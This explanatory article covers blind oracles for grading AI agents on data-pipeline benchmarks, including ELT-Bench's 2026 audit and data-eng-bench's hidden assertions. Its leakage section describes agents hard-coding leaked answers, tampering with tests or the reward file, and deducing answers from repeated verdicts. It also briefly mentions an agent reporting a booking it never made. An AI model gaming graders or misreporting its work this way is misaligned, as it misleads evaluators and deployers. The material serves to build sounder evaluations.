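# Blind Grading of AI Agents' Outputs: Hidden Answers, Leakage and the Review of Graders

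## What a blind oracle is and what it must keep apart

A blind oracle is a program that grades an AI agent's work against an expected answer that the agent never sees. Researchers use such graders in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they compare AI systems, wherever a program can check the result, such as a database table with the right figures, a repaired piece of software, or a password that a locked program accepts. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that companies decide which model to deploy partly by these scores. An error in a grader can therefore affect which model a company deploys.

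An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line, a database or a browser. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent, collects its output and calls the *oracle*, the part that decides whether the output is correct. The oracle compares the output with an *expected answer* (the output, value or table that counts as correct) and returns a *verdict*, either pass/fail or a score. Benchmark authors often compute the expected answer by running a *reference solution*, their own working solution to the task. *Hidden data* is everything that must stay secret for the grading to work, such as expected answers and unreleased test inputs.

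Documents use different names for the oracle. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls it a "grader", and Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, treats a benchmark's "reward function" as its oracle. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state in which the agent left its environment. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript with a confirmation even though the database contains no reservation. Blind oracles usually check the outcome.

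### Data pipelines and dbt models

Data pipelines suit this kind of grading because they produce tables, which a program can compare. A data pipeline is code that extracts data from its sources, loads it into a database and transforms it there into tables for analysis. For example, a shop might record orders in one system and refunds in another. Its pipeline would copy both into one database and compute a table of each customer's net spending.

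For the transformation step many data teams use dbt, short for "data build tool". A dbt *model* has nothing to do with machine learning. It is typically a text file with one query in SQL, the standard language for questions to a database. When the team runs dbt, the tool executes the query inside the database and saves the result, usually as a table or as a view (a stored query that behaves like a table). One model can refer to another by name, and dbt works out from these references the order in which to build them. A model for the shop's net table might read:

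```sql
select
  o.customer,
  o.ordered - coalesce(r.refunded, 0) as net
from {{ ref('order_totals') }} o
left join {{ ref('refund_totals') }} r
  on r.customer = o.customer
```

The query subtracts each customer's refunds from their order total, using zero for customers with no refunds. Suppose customer A places orders totaling 40 and is refunded 10, while customer B places orders totaling 60 and is refunded nothing. The correct table has two rows, with 30 for A and 60 for B.

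An agent writing this model can make small mistakes that still produce a plausible table. If it forgets the refunds, A comes out at 40. If it leaves out the zero, B's net is empty, because in SQL 60 minus an unknown amount is unknown. If it books A's refund against B, the table shows A at 40 and B at 50.

### One graded run, from task text to score

Harbor's *Task Structure* documents the file layout of a framework that several agent benchmarks share, and the shop's table fits this layout easily. The benchmark's author writes a file with the task text ("build a table of net spending per customer") and folders for the environment, the tests and, optionally, the reference solution. The environment can be a container, a closed-off set of files and processes that behaves much like a separate computer. The harness starts the container and passes the task text to the agent. For grading, the harness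 copies the tests folder into the container and runs a script from it. The script checks the agent's table and writes a 1 or a 0 into a reward file, which the harness reads as the verdict.

Whether the oracle is blind depends on who can read and write what at each of these steps. For the shop's table, a safe division looks like this (the operator is the person or team that runs the evaluation):

| Step | What the agent can read | What the agent can write | What stays out of its reach |
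|---|---|---|---|
| The harness sets up the task | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | All files |
| The agent works | Task text, order and refund records, output of its own commands | Its work folder and its own tables | Expected table, tests, reference solution |
| The harness collects the output | Nothing, since it has stopped | Nothing | The collected copy |
| The oracle grades | Only the inputs that the oracle feeds to the agent's code, if it reruns that code | Only the output of that code | Expected table, comparison, reward file |
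| The operator records the score | Nothing | Nothing | Verdict and logs |

Harbor's basic layout does not by itself secure the grading step, because the tests run in the container where the agent worked, alongside any files and programs it left there. The reward file is in that container too. A task's author can reduce the risk by running the agent and the test script as different operating-system users with different permissions. A stronger option, which Harbor (2026) announced in May, moves the grading into a second sandbox, another closed-off environment, and the harness copies over only the files that the task declares, such as a single answer file. The tests then cannot check anything else, such as a running web server that the task asked the agent to start.

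In *CrackMeBench* (2026), agents reverse-engineer compiled programs to find, for instance, the password a program accepts. The benchmark sets separate permissions for each folder. The agent can read the task folder but not change it, and can both read and write in its work folder. The harness has a folder that the agent can only read, through which submissions enter a queue. The agent's container has no network connection and holds none of the oracle's secrets. The oracle runs outside the container on clean copies of the task files.

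### Three ways to know what is correct

Separation does not help if the oracle's expected answer is wrong. Software testers have worked on this difficulty for decades. The *oracle problem* is the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour on a given input. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in print in 1978, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collected 694 publications on the subject up to 2012. Testers have automated generating inputs far better than judging outputs, and often a person still has to check the outputs. The extreme case is a program that people wrote because nobody had the answer. A data pipeline comes close to that, since the shop builds the net table because it does not have one.

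Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function D that takes a record a of a program's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. They also define an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has outside trivial cases. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct. D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything correct.

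Those definitions let us define precisely the two errors that matter in grading agents. A *false pass* is a wrong or missing solution that the oracle accepts, and a *false failure* is a correct solution that it rejects. A sound oracle never produces a false pass, and a complete oracle never produces a false failure. Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, so a benchmark's author usually must accept some risk of one error or the other.

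The simplest basis for a verdict is a *stored answer*. The author works out A 30, B 60 once and saves the table, and the oracle compares each submission with it. Such an oracle rejects all three of the faulty tables above. But a new order makes the stored table obsolete, and a careless exact comparison can reject a correct table because its rows are sorted differently or a cell reads 30.00 instead of 30. If the author did the sum wrong, the oracle rejects every correct solution.

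With *recomputation*, the oracle runs a second program on the same inputs and compares the two outputs. Testers call the second program a pseudo-oracle, and someone independent, such as another team, has to write it. This method also rejects A 40, B 50, and it still works when the orders change or when the oracle uses inputs that the agent never saw. *CrackMeBench* uses a similar method, in which the oracle runs the original program on the agent's proposed password and checks whether the program accepts it. Recomputation does not catch a shared misreading, though. If the task asks for monthly figures without saying whether a refund counts in the month of the order or the month of the repayment, both programs may implement the reading that the task's author did not intend. They may also implement different readings, in which case the oracle fails an agent that did nothing unreasonable.

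An *invariant* is a property that every correct output must have, and an oracle can check it without holding the whole output. The shop's orders come to 100 and its refunds to 10, so the net table must total 90. That check rejects the table without refunds, which totals 100, and the table with the empty cell, which totals 30. It also accepts the incorrect table A 40, B 50, which is a false pass. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the check is complete but far from sound, because even among tables with whole, non-negative amounts, 91 total 90 and only one of them is correct.

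Adding more invariants does not necessarily help. dbt's ready-made tests include checks that no customer appears twice and that no value is missing, and the wrong table passes both. It also satisfies the rule that no customer's net exceeds what they ordered. The rule that a customer without refunds keeps the full amount does expose the error, because it fixes B at 60. But combined with the total, it also fixes A at 30, so the author has written down the whole answer in another form.

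Testers can detect more errors with *metamorphic* checks, which test a relation between two runs of the same program. Barr and colleagues give the example of the exponential function, where eᵃ times e⁻ᵃ must equal 1 for any a. For the shop, the oracle could add another refund of 5 for customer A and rerun the agent's pipeline. A's net should fall by 5 and B's should stay the same. If the pipeline books A's refunds against B, B's net falls instead, and the oracle can detect the error without having any expected figures.

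An invariant can also be false, which causes correct outputs to be marked as failures. Software tools can infer likely invariants from a program's observed runs, and people then filter the results. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment on one such tool, Daikon, in which the people filtering misclassified half of the incorrect invariants. It is probably safer for a benchmark's author to derive invariants from the task itself, as with the total of 90, than from the runs of a program that may have faults.

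False failures often start in the task text. In one example from Anthropic, a task asks for a script without specifying a file path, but the tests assume a particular one, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. In a less clear-cut example, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the user than the one the benchmark required, but an airline might disagree. To avoid such disputes, Anthropic's rule is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on any submission.

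Authors can catch some of these faults by running the reference solution through the oracle before testing any agent. Harbor provides an "Oracle agent" for this, which, despite its name, executes the reference solution and grades nothing. A pass shows that the task is solvable and that the oracle accepts at least one correct answer. It doesn't rule out false passes, since an oracle that accepted every submission would accept this one too. To check for false passes, the author needs a submission that should fail, such as one that does no work. Chen calls both kinds of test *known-answer controls* and argues that benchmark authors neglect them because they treat the reward function as the definition of success and so never test it.

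### Two meanings of "blind"

So far, "blind" has meant that the agent cannot see the expected answer. It can also mean that the grader cannot see the agent's draft. *Blind Oracle*, an unsigned online guide to this technique, last updated in June 2026, recommends it for graders that are language models. If such a grader receives the question and the submitted answer in the same prompt, it tends to judge whether the answer looks plausible rather than whether it is correct, because it has nothing independent to compare the answer with. In the guide's procedure, the grader first derives the expected value from the question or from a reference, without access to the draft. A separate step then extracts the observed value from the draft, and a fixed rule such as an exact match compares the two. The agent's notes on its reasoning count as part of the draft, since they can pass on the same errors.

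*Blind Oracle* cites Chain-of-Verification as evidence. In this method, a model answers checking questions without seeing its own first draft. The method raised a factual accuracy score from 55.9 to 71.4, but the variant that achieved this also revised the draft, so hiding the draft may account for only part of the gain.

This second kind of blindness matters when a language model grades and must work out the correct answer itself, and it matters most when one model both writes and checks within a single conversation. It matters little for the shop's table, because the author settled on A 30, B 60 before any agent started, and a program that compares two tables cannot drift toward the agent's version. The danger would return if the author revised the stored table after reading the agents' submissions.

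Some graders use only part of the technique. In a worked example from Anthropic, one agent writes a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric vehicles, with quotations from its sources. The grader then fetches every cited web page, searches it for the quoted words and checks that they support the claim. *Blind Oracle* describes this grader as close to the technique but not a pure case. It gathers its own evidence and does not see the writer's reasoning, but it derives no expected value before it reads the draft.

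### Three routes of leakage

*Leakage* is any route by which hidden data reaches the agent, or by which the agent influences the verdict other than through its work.

In the most direct case, *the answer reaches the agent*. The author may have left the expected table in a folder the agent can open or on a website it can visit. An agent that finds A 30, B 60 can write a query that returns those two rows as constants, and an oracle that checks only the finished table will pass a pipeline that computes nothing. Strict permissions during the run do not prevent every leak. Houlamy and colleagues note that no framework can hide solutions a benchmark has already published, because a model may recall them from its training data.

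*The agent can also reach the grader.* An agent that cannot read the answer can still pass if it can alter the tests, the tools they call or the file that holds the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues list six classes of attack on graders, and their account shows why stopping the agent before grading begins is not enough. An oracle often has to run the agent's code, and the agent continues to act through that code.

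In the shop's benchmark, an oracle that compares the finished table with a stored answer exposes little because it runs none of the agent's code, but it cannot distinguish a working pipeline from two typed-in rows. Fresh inputs, or the metamorphic check with the extra refund, would reveal the typed-in rows, but both require the oracle to run the agent's untrusted code.

Even with both of those routes closed, *the agent can work out the answer from the verdicts* if it may submit more than once and sees the results. Suppose all amounts are whole numbers and the agent has read only the order totals, so that A's net lies between 0 and 40 and B's between 0 and 60. If the oracle passes or fails the table as a whole, an agent that guesses has 41 × 61 = 2,501 tables to try. If the oracle reports on each row separately, 61 submissions are enough, because each tests a value for A and a value for B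 at the same time.

*CrackMeBench* limits the number of submissions and scores any excess as a failure. Houlamy and colleagues' framework, SplitBench, goes further by reporting results only to the operator, so the agent receives no feedback from the evaluation. An agent that misnames a column in an otherwise correct table therefore has no second chance to fix the name.

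## ELT-Bench: comparing a pipeline's tables with a hidden answer

The shop's net table is about the smallest output an oracle can compare with a stored answer. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) applied the same method to complete extract, load, transform (ELT) pipelines. Its 100 pipelines draw on 835 source tables and must produce 203 data models. The agent uses dbt to build these data models, which are finished tables for analysts. The first agents did very badly, but when researchers audited the benchmark in 2026, they traced a third of the mismatches they examined to the benchmark itself.

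### From source data to two scores

For each pipeline, the agent starts with a folder of files. One file holds the connection details for the data sources and for the warehouse, the large database where all the tables must end up. Another lists the tables to build, with a short description of each column in plain English. The agent also gets descriptions of the source tables, a starter file, and documentation for Airbyte, a tool that copies data from sources into a warehouse. In 60 of the pipelines, the data is spread over five kinds of source, including a relational database, a web interface and flat files. The agent must configure Airbyte, run the copying jobs, and write and run the dbt models. It does not get the expected tables or the SQL that produces them.

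Jin and colleagues produced those expected tables by building every pipeline themselves, at three to five hours each, and exporting the results. They took 78 of the databases from Bird, a benchmark in which models translate questions into SQL, and turned Bird's questions into columns. For example, a question about which of one director's films has the highest average score became a column listing every director's top-scoring film. Earlier research had found many errors in Bird, so the team checked the SQL they reused and ran about ten test queries on each finished table. The other 22 databases came from dbt packages published by Fivetran, a data software company.

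Grading starts with the loaded data. For each source table, the harness counts the rows that arrived in the warehouse:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM source_table;
```

A pipeline passes the loading stage only if every loaded table has the same number of rows as the original. This invariant catches a common mistake, which is running the same copying job more than once. An agent that runs the job three times on a table of 100 rows ends up with 300, and Jin and colleagues saw repeated jobs in as many as 12 tasks for a single agent. A table with the right number of rows but garbled values would pass this check, though the oracle would probably catch the damage when it checks the finished tables.

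For those, the harness runs a second query on each data model:

```sql
SELECT * FROM data_model ORDER BY unique_key;
```

The unique key is a column, or a combination of columns, that identifies each row, such as the customer in the shop's table. Jin and colleagues chose it by hand for every model. Sorting by it puts the agent's rows and the expected rows in the same order, which removes one cause of false failures. The harness saves the result as a file and compares it with the expected file, column by column. A model is correct if it has the same number of rows and contains every expected column with the expected values, even if it also has extra columns.

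A model fails if even one of its columns is wrong, so the scores understate how much of the work is correct. In the audit, a newer agent matched 1,572 of the 2,232 expected columns in the tables it had built (70%), but only 46 of the 203 models passed (23%).

The benchmark reports two success rates:

- loading rate = pipelines with all source data loaded ÷ 100
- transformation rate = correct data models ÷ 203

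The transformation rate measures the whole pipeline, because a pipeline that fails to load its data also fails on all its data models. SWE-Agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands, scored 37% on loading and 1% on transformation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Jin and colleagues loaded the tables for it in advance, it built 4.9% of the data models correctly. The best combination in the original tests was another agent program, OpenHands CodeActAgent, with the same language model, which scored 73% on loading and 11.3% on transformation.

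Only the way a run is set up keeps the expected answers hidden from the agent. According to the instructions in the code repository, *ELT Bench*, the set-up script downloads the source data and the expected tables together. Anyone can also get the expected tables for three warehouses from the dataset page, *ELT-Bench Inputs*. An operator has to keep the agent away from both the local copy and the public one. The tables on that page are at version 5, so two scores are comparable only if they were graded against the same version.

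### The 2026 audit

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) first reran SWE-Agent with a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success rate rose from 37% to 96% on loading and from 1% to 22.66% on transformation, or from 2 data models to 46. After they corrected the grading, the same agent and language model reached 32.51% on transformation, or 66 data models. Both language models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't show what current agents can do. The 1% starting point also somewhat exaggerates the progress, since OpenHands had reached 11.3% with the older language model.

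The researchers suspected the grader because systems that translate single questions into SQL now exceed 81% accuracy on related tests, yet 87 of the 96 pipelines that had loaded failed at transformation. Six of those 87 did not produce the tables, which left 660 mismatched columns across 81 failed tasks to explain.

In the Auditor stage of the Auditor-Corrector method, an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 received the column descriptions, source tables, expected tables, and the agent's SQL and output for one failed task. For each mismatched column, it proposed a possible cause, rewrote the SQL and ran it, repeating this until the result matched the expected column in every row. This worked for 630 columns, but it found no reasonable matching query for the other 30. A data engineer then read all the reports and put each column in one category.

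| Error charged to | Category | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Flawed SQL logic | 221 | Returns one film as the costliest to replace, although several tie |
| Agent | Wrong type of join | 157 | Drops valid rows that have no partner in the other table |
| Agent | Wrong data source | 38 | Reads the wrong column of the right table |
| Agent | Gap in domain knowledge | 16 | Takes "winnings" to mean race victories instead of points |
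| Agent | Key generation | 6 | Builds row identifiers differently, so rows do not line up |
| Agent | Empty values | 4 | Fails to sort empty values first |
| Benchmark | Overly rigid script | 156 | Rejects 0.0441 where the stored answer is 4.41 (percent) |
| Benchmark | Ambiguous description | 32 | "2010 season" in a sport whose seasons span two years |
| Benchmark | Wrong expected values | 30 | Marks a user ranked about 306th as the "most influential" |

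The benchmark was at fault in 218 of the 660 columns (33.0%). At least one such column appeared in 67 of the 81 failed tasks (82.7%), but 55 of those 67 tasks also contained errors by the agent. The other 12 failed because of the benchmark alone.

Zanoli and colleagues call the largest benchmark category "evaluation false positives", meaning false failures, where the script flagged an error that wasn't there. In their example, the task asks for each country's GNP growth rate, and the agent correctly divides the change by the old value. For Aruba it gets 0.0441, but the stored answer is 4.41. Because the script compares the values as text, it marks all 178 countries with a value as wrong.

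The ambiguous column is meant to hold the number of matches each football team won in the 2010 season. The agent used the season that ended in 2010, but the expected values fit the one that began that year. The agent's values matched the expected ones for about 40% of the teams.

The "most influential user" column is a stranger case. It should contain a 1 for every post by the most influential user of an online forum and a 0 for all others. The expected answer marks 56 of the 91,966 posts, written by two users who each have a reputation score of exactly 995, although the highest score on the forum is 87,393. Zanoli and colleagues tried five ordinary interpretations, such as the highest reputation or the most posts, and none reproduced the column. Yet all five matched more than 98% of the rows, because nearly every row is 0. A column of all zeros would match 99.94%. So a benchmark's author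 can't fix this kind of fault by accepting near matches.

This column also shows the risk of letting the auditing model see the expected answers. The rule "reputation equals 995" reproduces the column perfectly, and the column counts as an error only because no reader of the task would think of that rule. For the 630 columns where the model found a match, the match proves only that some query can produce the expected values from the source data, not that the description asks for that query. A model that searches until the numbers agree may settle on a reading that only someone who knew the answer would choose, and then mark the agent wrong for missing it. *Blind Oracle* recommends instead that the grader derive its own value before it compares anything.

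Zanoli and colleagues did use that order for the 30 columns without a match. Three data engineers wrote their own queries from the task and the source data, without seeing the stored answers or the model's proposals. On average, a pair of engineers agreed on 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer agreed with the model on 36.7%. For six columns, the three engineers got three different results. Zanoli and colleagues concluded that no correction would be reliable and removed the 30 columns. They didn't run the same test on a sample of the other 630 columns, which would have shown how often a competent reader arrives at the expected answer.

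### Agreement between annotators

The audit's best-known reliability figure is a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Three annotators classified a random sample of 50 columns. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, with a reported kappa of 0.85. That kappa implies a chance agreement of about 64%, since (0.947 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) ≈ 0.85. Kappa was 0.755 for the exact category, which was one of 14 when subtypes are counted separately.

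These values are high, but the annotators worked only from the auditing model's reports and instructions. Their agreement shows that different people draw the same conclusion from a report. If the report's diagnosis is wrong, they will probably all repeat it. The data engineer who read every report found no core diagnosis to correct. This is somewhat reassuring, but the engineer was also reading explanations already written to fit the expected answer.

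### Repairs and tolerances

In the Corrector stage, Zanoli and colleagues rewrote the comparison script to accept "true" for 1, small rounding differences, a fraction for a percentage, different ways of writing an empty value, and any row order if the task specifies none. This change alone raised the number of correct models from 46 to 61. Removing the 30 columns without changing the script raised it from 46 to 50. Both repairs together raised it to 66, one more than their separate gains add up to, so at least one model needed both.

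They left the 32 ambiguous columns alone, reasoning that agents should be able to handle unclear requirements. That seems hard to defend for the 2010 season. An analyst could ask a colleague which season was meant, but the agent had nobody to ask, and either choice was reasonable. Anthropic's rule that two experts should independently reach the same verdict would exclude such a column from the benchmark.

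Any tolerance that prevents false failures can also allow false passes. If the script ignored a factor of 100 in every numeric column, it would accept an amount in cents where the task asked for dollars. If it treated every empty cell as zero, a customer who had never rated a product would look the same as one whose average rating was zero. Such rules are safest when the author limits them to particular columns.

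To test the new script, three engineers compared the agent's values with the expected ones in 50 columns, without knowing what either script had decided. The engineers agreed with the new script on all 20 columns that it accepted and the old one rejected, which is good evidence that the repairs stopped the script from rejecting correct values.

The engineers also reviewed 15 of the 474 columns that both scripts had rejected, and judged 7 of them equivalent to the expected answer. The audit had counted all 474 as the agent's errors, except for the 32 ambiguous columns. If this small sample is representative, it counted far too many columns as the agent's errors, and the corrected score of 32.51% is still too low. The paper's account of these columns is inconsistent. Zanoli and colleagues report zero agreement between the scripts and the engineers, but by their own count the two should agree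 on the remaining 8. Elsewhere they give the number of columns still mismatched as 348 instead of 474.

The audit provides much less evidence about false passes, because the Auditor examined only mismatched columns and so found wrong expected values only where the agent had disagreed with them. If whoever wrote the shop's table had booked A's refund against B, and the agent had made the same mistake, the two tables would match and nobody would check further. The 50-column test included 15 of the 1,572 columns that both scripts accepted, and the engineers found no fault in them. But they compared the agent's values with the stored ones, so they would have missed a mistake common to both. The sample is also so small that up to 18% of the accepted columns could be faulty (at 95% confidence).

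The audit covered only one agent's failures, partly because a full run of SWE-Agent takes more than two days and costs $343. As a check, Zanoli and colleagues graded a second, simpler agent with both versions of the benchmark. Under the old version, it got 41 models correct, five fewer than SWE-Agent. Under the new version, both agents got 66 correct, though not the same 66.

Tengjun Jin is an author of both the original benchmark and the audit. Familiarity with the benchmark presumably helped, and the audit's results are unfavorable to the original. Still, telling an agent's error from an ambiguous task takes judgment, and on that question an audit by people with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

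### Inputs that single out one answer

Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DataClawEval*, tried to prevent such faults while building a benchmark. Their 100 tasks start from code that professional data engineers wrote for real use. The original instructions and test data were not available, so a language model infers from the code what the user probably wanted and invents suitable input tables. The code serves as the reference solution.

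Invented data can easily be too simple. Suppose it contained only shop customers who had received refunds. The query in the shop's model uses a left join, which keeps customers without refunds. An inner join would drop them, but with this data both queries return the same table, and the oracle would pass an agent that had chosen the wrong one. Meng and colleagues look for such gaps with a validation loop:

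1. They run the reference code on the invented inputs and check that it produces valid output.
2. Experts change the code so that it still runs but computes something else.
3. They run the changed code on the same inputs. If its output equals the reference output, the language model revises the inputs or the task description, and the loop starts again.
4. Experts write a grading script for the task. It must give the reference code full marks and the changed code less.
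5. Experts review the task description, inputs, code and grader together.

In the shop example, replacing the left join with an inner join would expose the problem, and adding a customer without refunds would solve it. Meng and colleagues call a task *answer-identifiable* when its inputs separate the correct program from incorrect ones. The fourth step is to run two known-answer controls, one correct and one wrong. The audit of ELT-Bench had no deliberately wrong submission.

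They then tested 16 models, most of them newer than those in the ELT-Bench audit, and withheld the reference code and the grader until each run had ended. The best, GPT 5.5, averaged 74.9 out of 100. This score isn't comparable with ELT-Bench's percentages because it allows partial credit and usually gives 30% of its weight to how the agent worked, such as whether it checked its own output. Of the 292 runs that scored below 50, 102 finished without an error message but wrote a wrong table, so a grader that only checked whether the pipeline ran would have passed them.

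Meng and colleagues also asked two language models to grade one agent's work by the same criteria. The models' average scores were 82.1 and 84.4, compared with 74.3 from the scripts. The gap alone doesn't prove the language models wrong, because the scripts served as the standard. But both models also awarded more than the maximum points on some criteria, in one case nearly three times the maximum.

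The validation loop distinguishes the reference code only from the mistakes that the experts thought of, so "unique" means unique among the programs they tried. It also tests the data more directly than the wording. For example, a task asking for wins in "the 2010 season" would pass the third step because counting the 2009/2010 season gives different totals from counting 2010/2011, but an agent could not know which season to use. The final review might catch this, but the reviewers can see the reference code and may read its meaning into the text. A stricter check would have engineers solve each task from its description and inputs alone, as the three engineers did for the 30 columns of ELT-Bench.

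## data-eng-bench: hidden assertions about what a pipeline must do

In August 2026, Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data warehouses, released data-eng-bench, a benchmark it built with the AI company Bespoke Labs. The benchmark tests the output against written requirements, one at a time, whereas ELT-Bench stores an expected table for each data model.

All 103 tasks use the same fictional retail business, whose data fills 579 source tables with about 8,000 columns. The agent gets an instruction, a dbt project and access to the warehouse. In 84 tasks it must build new models, from scratch or in a project whose existing models must keep working. In the other 19 it must find and fix a fault in an existing model. The median reference solution has four models, and the largest has 42.

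Many of the rules depend on the order of events. For example, a company that values its stock "first in, first out" calculates the cost of each sale from what it paid for the oldest units it still holds. If a shop buys 10 lamps at $4, then 10 more at $6, and sells 12, the cost is 10 × 4 + 2 × 6 = $52. Under "last in, first out", it is $68. If an agent confuses the two rules, the table it produces still looks normal.

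### What the assertions check

Each task in data-eng-bench has a hidden suite of 10 to 50 assertions, which are statements in a test program that must be true for the test to pass. After the agent finishes, the oracle runs the agent's dbt models to build their tables and then queries those tables. According to Snowflake, the assertions cover row grain (what a single row stands for), columns, formulas, edge cases, and whether a second run gives the same result.

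For the shop's net table, one assertion of each kind might look like this. The code is an illustration and does not come from the benchmark. In it, `query` returns a query's rows, `columns` returns a table's column names, and `run_dbt` rebuilds the tables.

```python
def test_grain():        # no customer has two rows
    assert query("""select customer from net_spending
                    group by customer
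                    having count(*) > 1""") == []

def test_columns():      # the required columns exist
    assert {"customer", "net"} <= columns("net_spending")

def test_formula():      # with refunds: net = ordered - refunded
    assert query("""select n.customer
                    from net_spending n
                    join order_totals o on o.customer = n.customer
                    join refund_totals r on r.customer = n.customer
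                    where n.net is distinct from
                          o.ordered - r.refunded""") == []

def test_no_refunds():   # edge case: B keeps the full amount
    assert query("""select net from net_spending
                    where customer = 'B'""") == [(60,)]

def test_second_run():   # building again changes nothing
    q = "select * from net_spending order by customer"
    before = query(q)
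    run_dbt()
    assert query(q) == before
```

The last test matters most for *incremental* models, in which dbt saves time on large tables by adding only the rows that are new since the previous run. A faulty incremental model adds the old rows again, so its table is correct after one run but has duplicates after two. Running dbt twice on the same data exposes this fault, but it doesn't show how the model handles records that arrive late or twice. Another benchmark, ArrivalBench, covers those cases.

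These five assertions reject all three faulty tables from the shop example, but they accept a table that contains only B's row. No customer appears twice, B has 60, and the formula test passes because it checks only customers in the table. An agent could produce this table by accidentally filtering out everyone with a refund. The author could add an assertion about missing customers, but only after thinking of that mistake. Comparing the output with a stored table of A 30 and B 60 would catch the mistake even if the author hadn't anticipated it.

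For the hardest tasks, the oracle also recomputes the expected result in Python. Again as an illustration:

```python
def test_recompute():
    expected = {}
    for customer, amount in query("select customer, amount from orders"):
        expected[customer] = expected.get(customer, 0) + amount
    for customer, amount in query("select customer, amount from refunds"):
        expected[customer] = expected.get(customer, 0) - amount
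    actual = query("select customer, net from net_spending")
    assert sorted(actual) == sorted(expected.items())
```

This test compares the whole table, so it rejects the one with only B's row. Python also suits rules like "first in, first out" because a program can go through the purchases one by one, while SQL needs a more roundabout query. An author who uses a different language from the agent is probably less likely to make the same coding mistake.

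### Invariants or a full comparison

In its announcement, Snowflake stresses invariants and presents them as an advantage over ADE-bench, an older benchmark of dbt tasks. But in the code repository, Snowflake Labs describes a test program that checks the tables "row by row against a reference solution". The difference matters because full comparisons mainly risk failing correct work, whereas the main risk with invariants is that incorrect work passes.

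Both descriptions can be true of the same benchmark. The Python recomputation produces a complete expected table, and a formula assertion that covers every row and column comes close to one. But the descriptions don't show which tasks get a full comparison and which rely on invariants alone, because that depends on each task's test file. Snowflake Labs mentions one task, about sales in different time zones, whose oracle can depend on ordering when the task runs on DuckDB, a small database program. That would be consistent with a test that compares rows in sequence. Snowflake Labs kept the task but says to treat its DuckDB result as advisory.

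### ADE-bench and its solution key

dbt Labs' *ADE-bench* relies more openly on stored answers. dbt Labs, the company behind dbt, supported the project, and the data analyst Benn Stancil describes its design in *Building a better data agent benchmark*. When the agent finishes, the harness copies the expected tables into the agent's container and loads them into the database. It replaces the project's test folder with the task's own tests and runs them. For each expected table, it generates two tests, one for whether the agent's table exists and one for whether its contents equal the expected contents. Authors can add tests by hand, for example to check that a model now produces a view instead of a table. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

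Authors can loosen the comparison by leaving out columns, turning off the equality test, or storing alternative answers for a task that has more than one. Storing alternatives would help with the ambiguous "2010 season" in ELT-Bench, because the author could store one table for each reading and accept either. This becomes clumsy when a task has several ambiguities, since three independent choices with two readings each would need eight tables.

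An author can write assertions that allow either value in each row, without adding tables. But the oracle would then also accept a table that uses one definition of the season for some teams and the other definition for the rest. Comparing the output with whole alternative tables prevents this.

Some questions, such as which marketing campaign performed best, have no exact answer. For these, ADE-bench uses multiple choice. In Stancil's example, an analyst has built a table of average lap times to find out whether racing drivers have become faster. The agent gets six possible criticisms of the analysis and must write the letters of the valid ones into a single-cell table. The agent's judgment can then be checked against a stored answer, and random guessing among the 64 combinations would be right less than 2% of the time. The format also makes the question easier, because in real work the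 agent isn't given a list of possible flaws.

ADE-bench checks its answer keys with an "agent" named sage, which runs the author's solution script and should pass every test. Like Harbor's Oracle agent, sage cannot reveal false passes.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

data-eng-bench also requires every assertion to pass before a task counts as solved. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of satisfying each assertion, and the assertions are independent of one another. With 30 assertions, its chance of passing the task is

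0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The chance is 90% with 10 assertions and 61% with 50. So work of the same quality can earn quite different scores depending on how many assertions the author split the requirements into.

Real assertions are not independent, because one wrong join can make ten of them fail together. For the same pass rate per assertion, this leaves more runs with no failures. If each of the 30 assertions still passes 99% of the time but the failures always coincide, the agent passes the task 99% of the time. If no two failures coincide, it passes 70% of the time. A task score therefore shows little about how much of a typical pipeline was right. Snowflake's scoring records the share of assertions that pass, but its published results table contains only the strict rates.

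A run of ADE-bench shows the gap between the two measures. Mitra (2026), in *DinoAI v3.0*, reported that his company's agent passed 254 of 258 tests (98.4%) but only 38 of 43 tasks (88.4%). These figures are the vendor's own and slightly inconsistent, because five tasks failed but only four tests did. Perhaps one task failed before its tests could run.

There is a good argument for strict scoring. If a ledger is right except for refunds across two currencies, an accountant can't use it until someone finds and fixes the error, and finding it may take longer than writing the query. Snowflake wants to separate agents that produce a plausible model from agents that get the whole pipeline right, and partial credit would make them harder to tell apart.

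But strict scoring magnifies the author's mistakes. If one assertion in 200 wrongly rejects correct work, and these faults are spread at random, about 14% of tasks with 30 assertions will contain at least one (1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14). In a benchmark of 103 such tasks, correct solutions would fail about 14. Running the reference solution would catch many of these faults, but not an assertion that enforces an arbitrary choice made in the reference solution.

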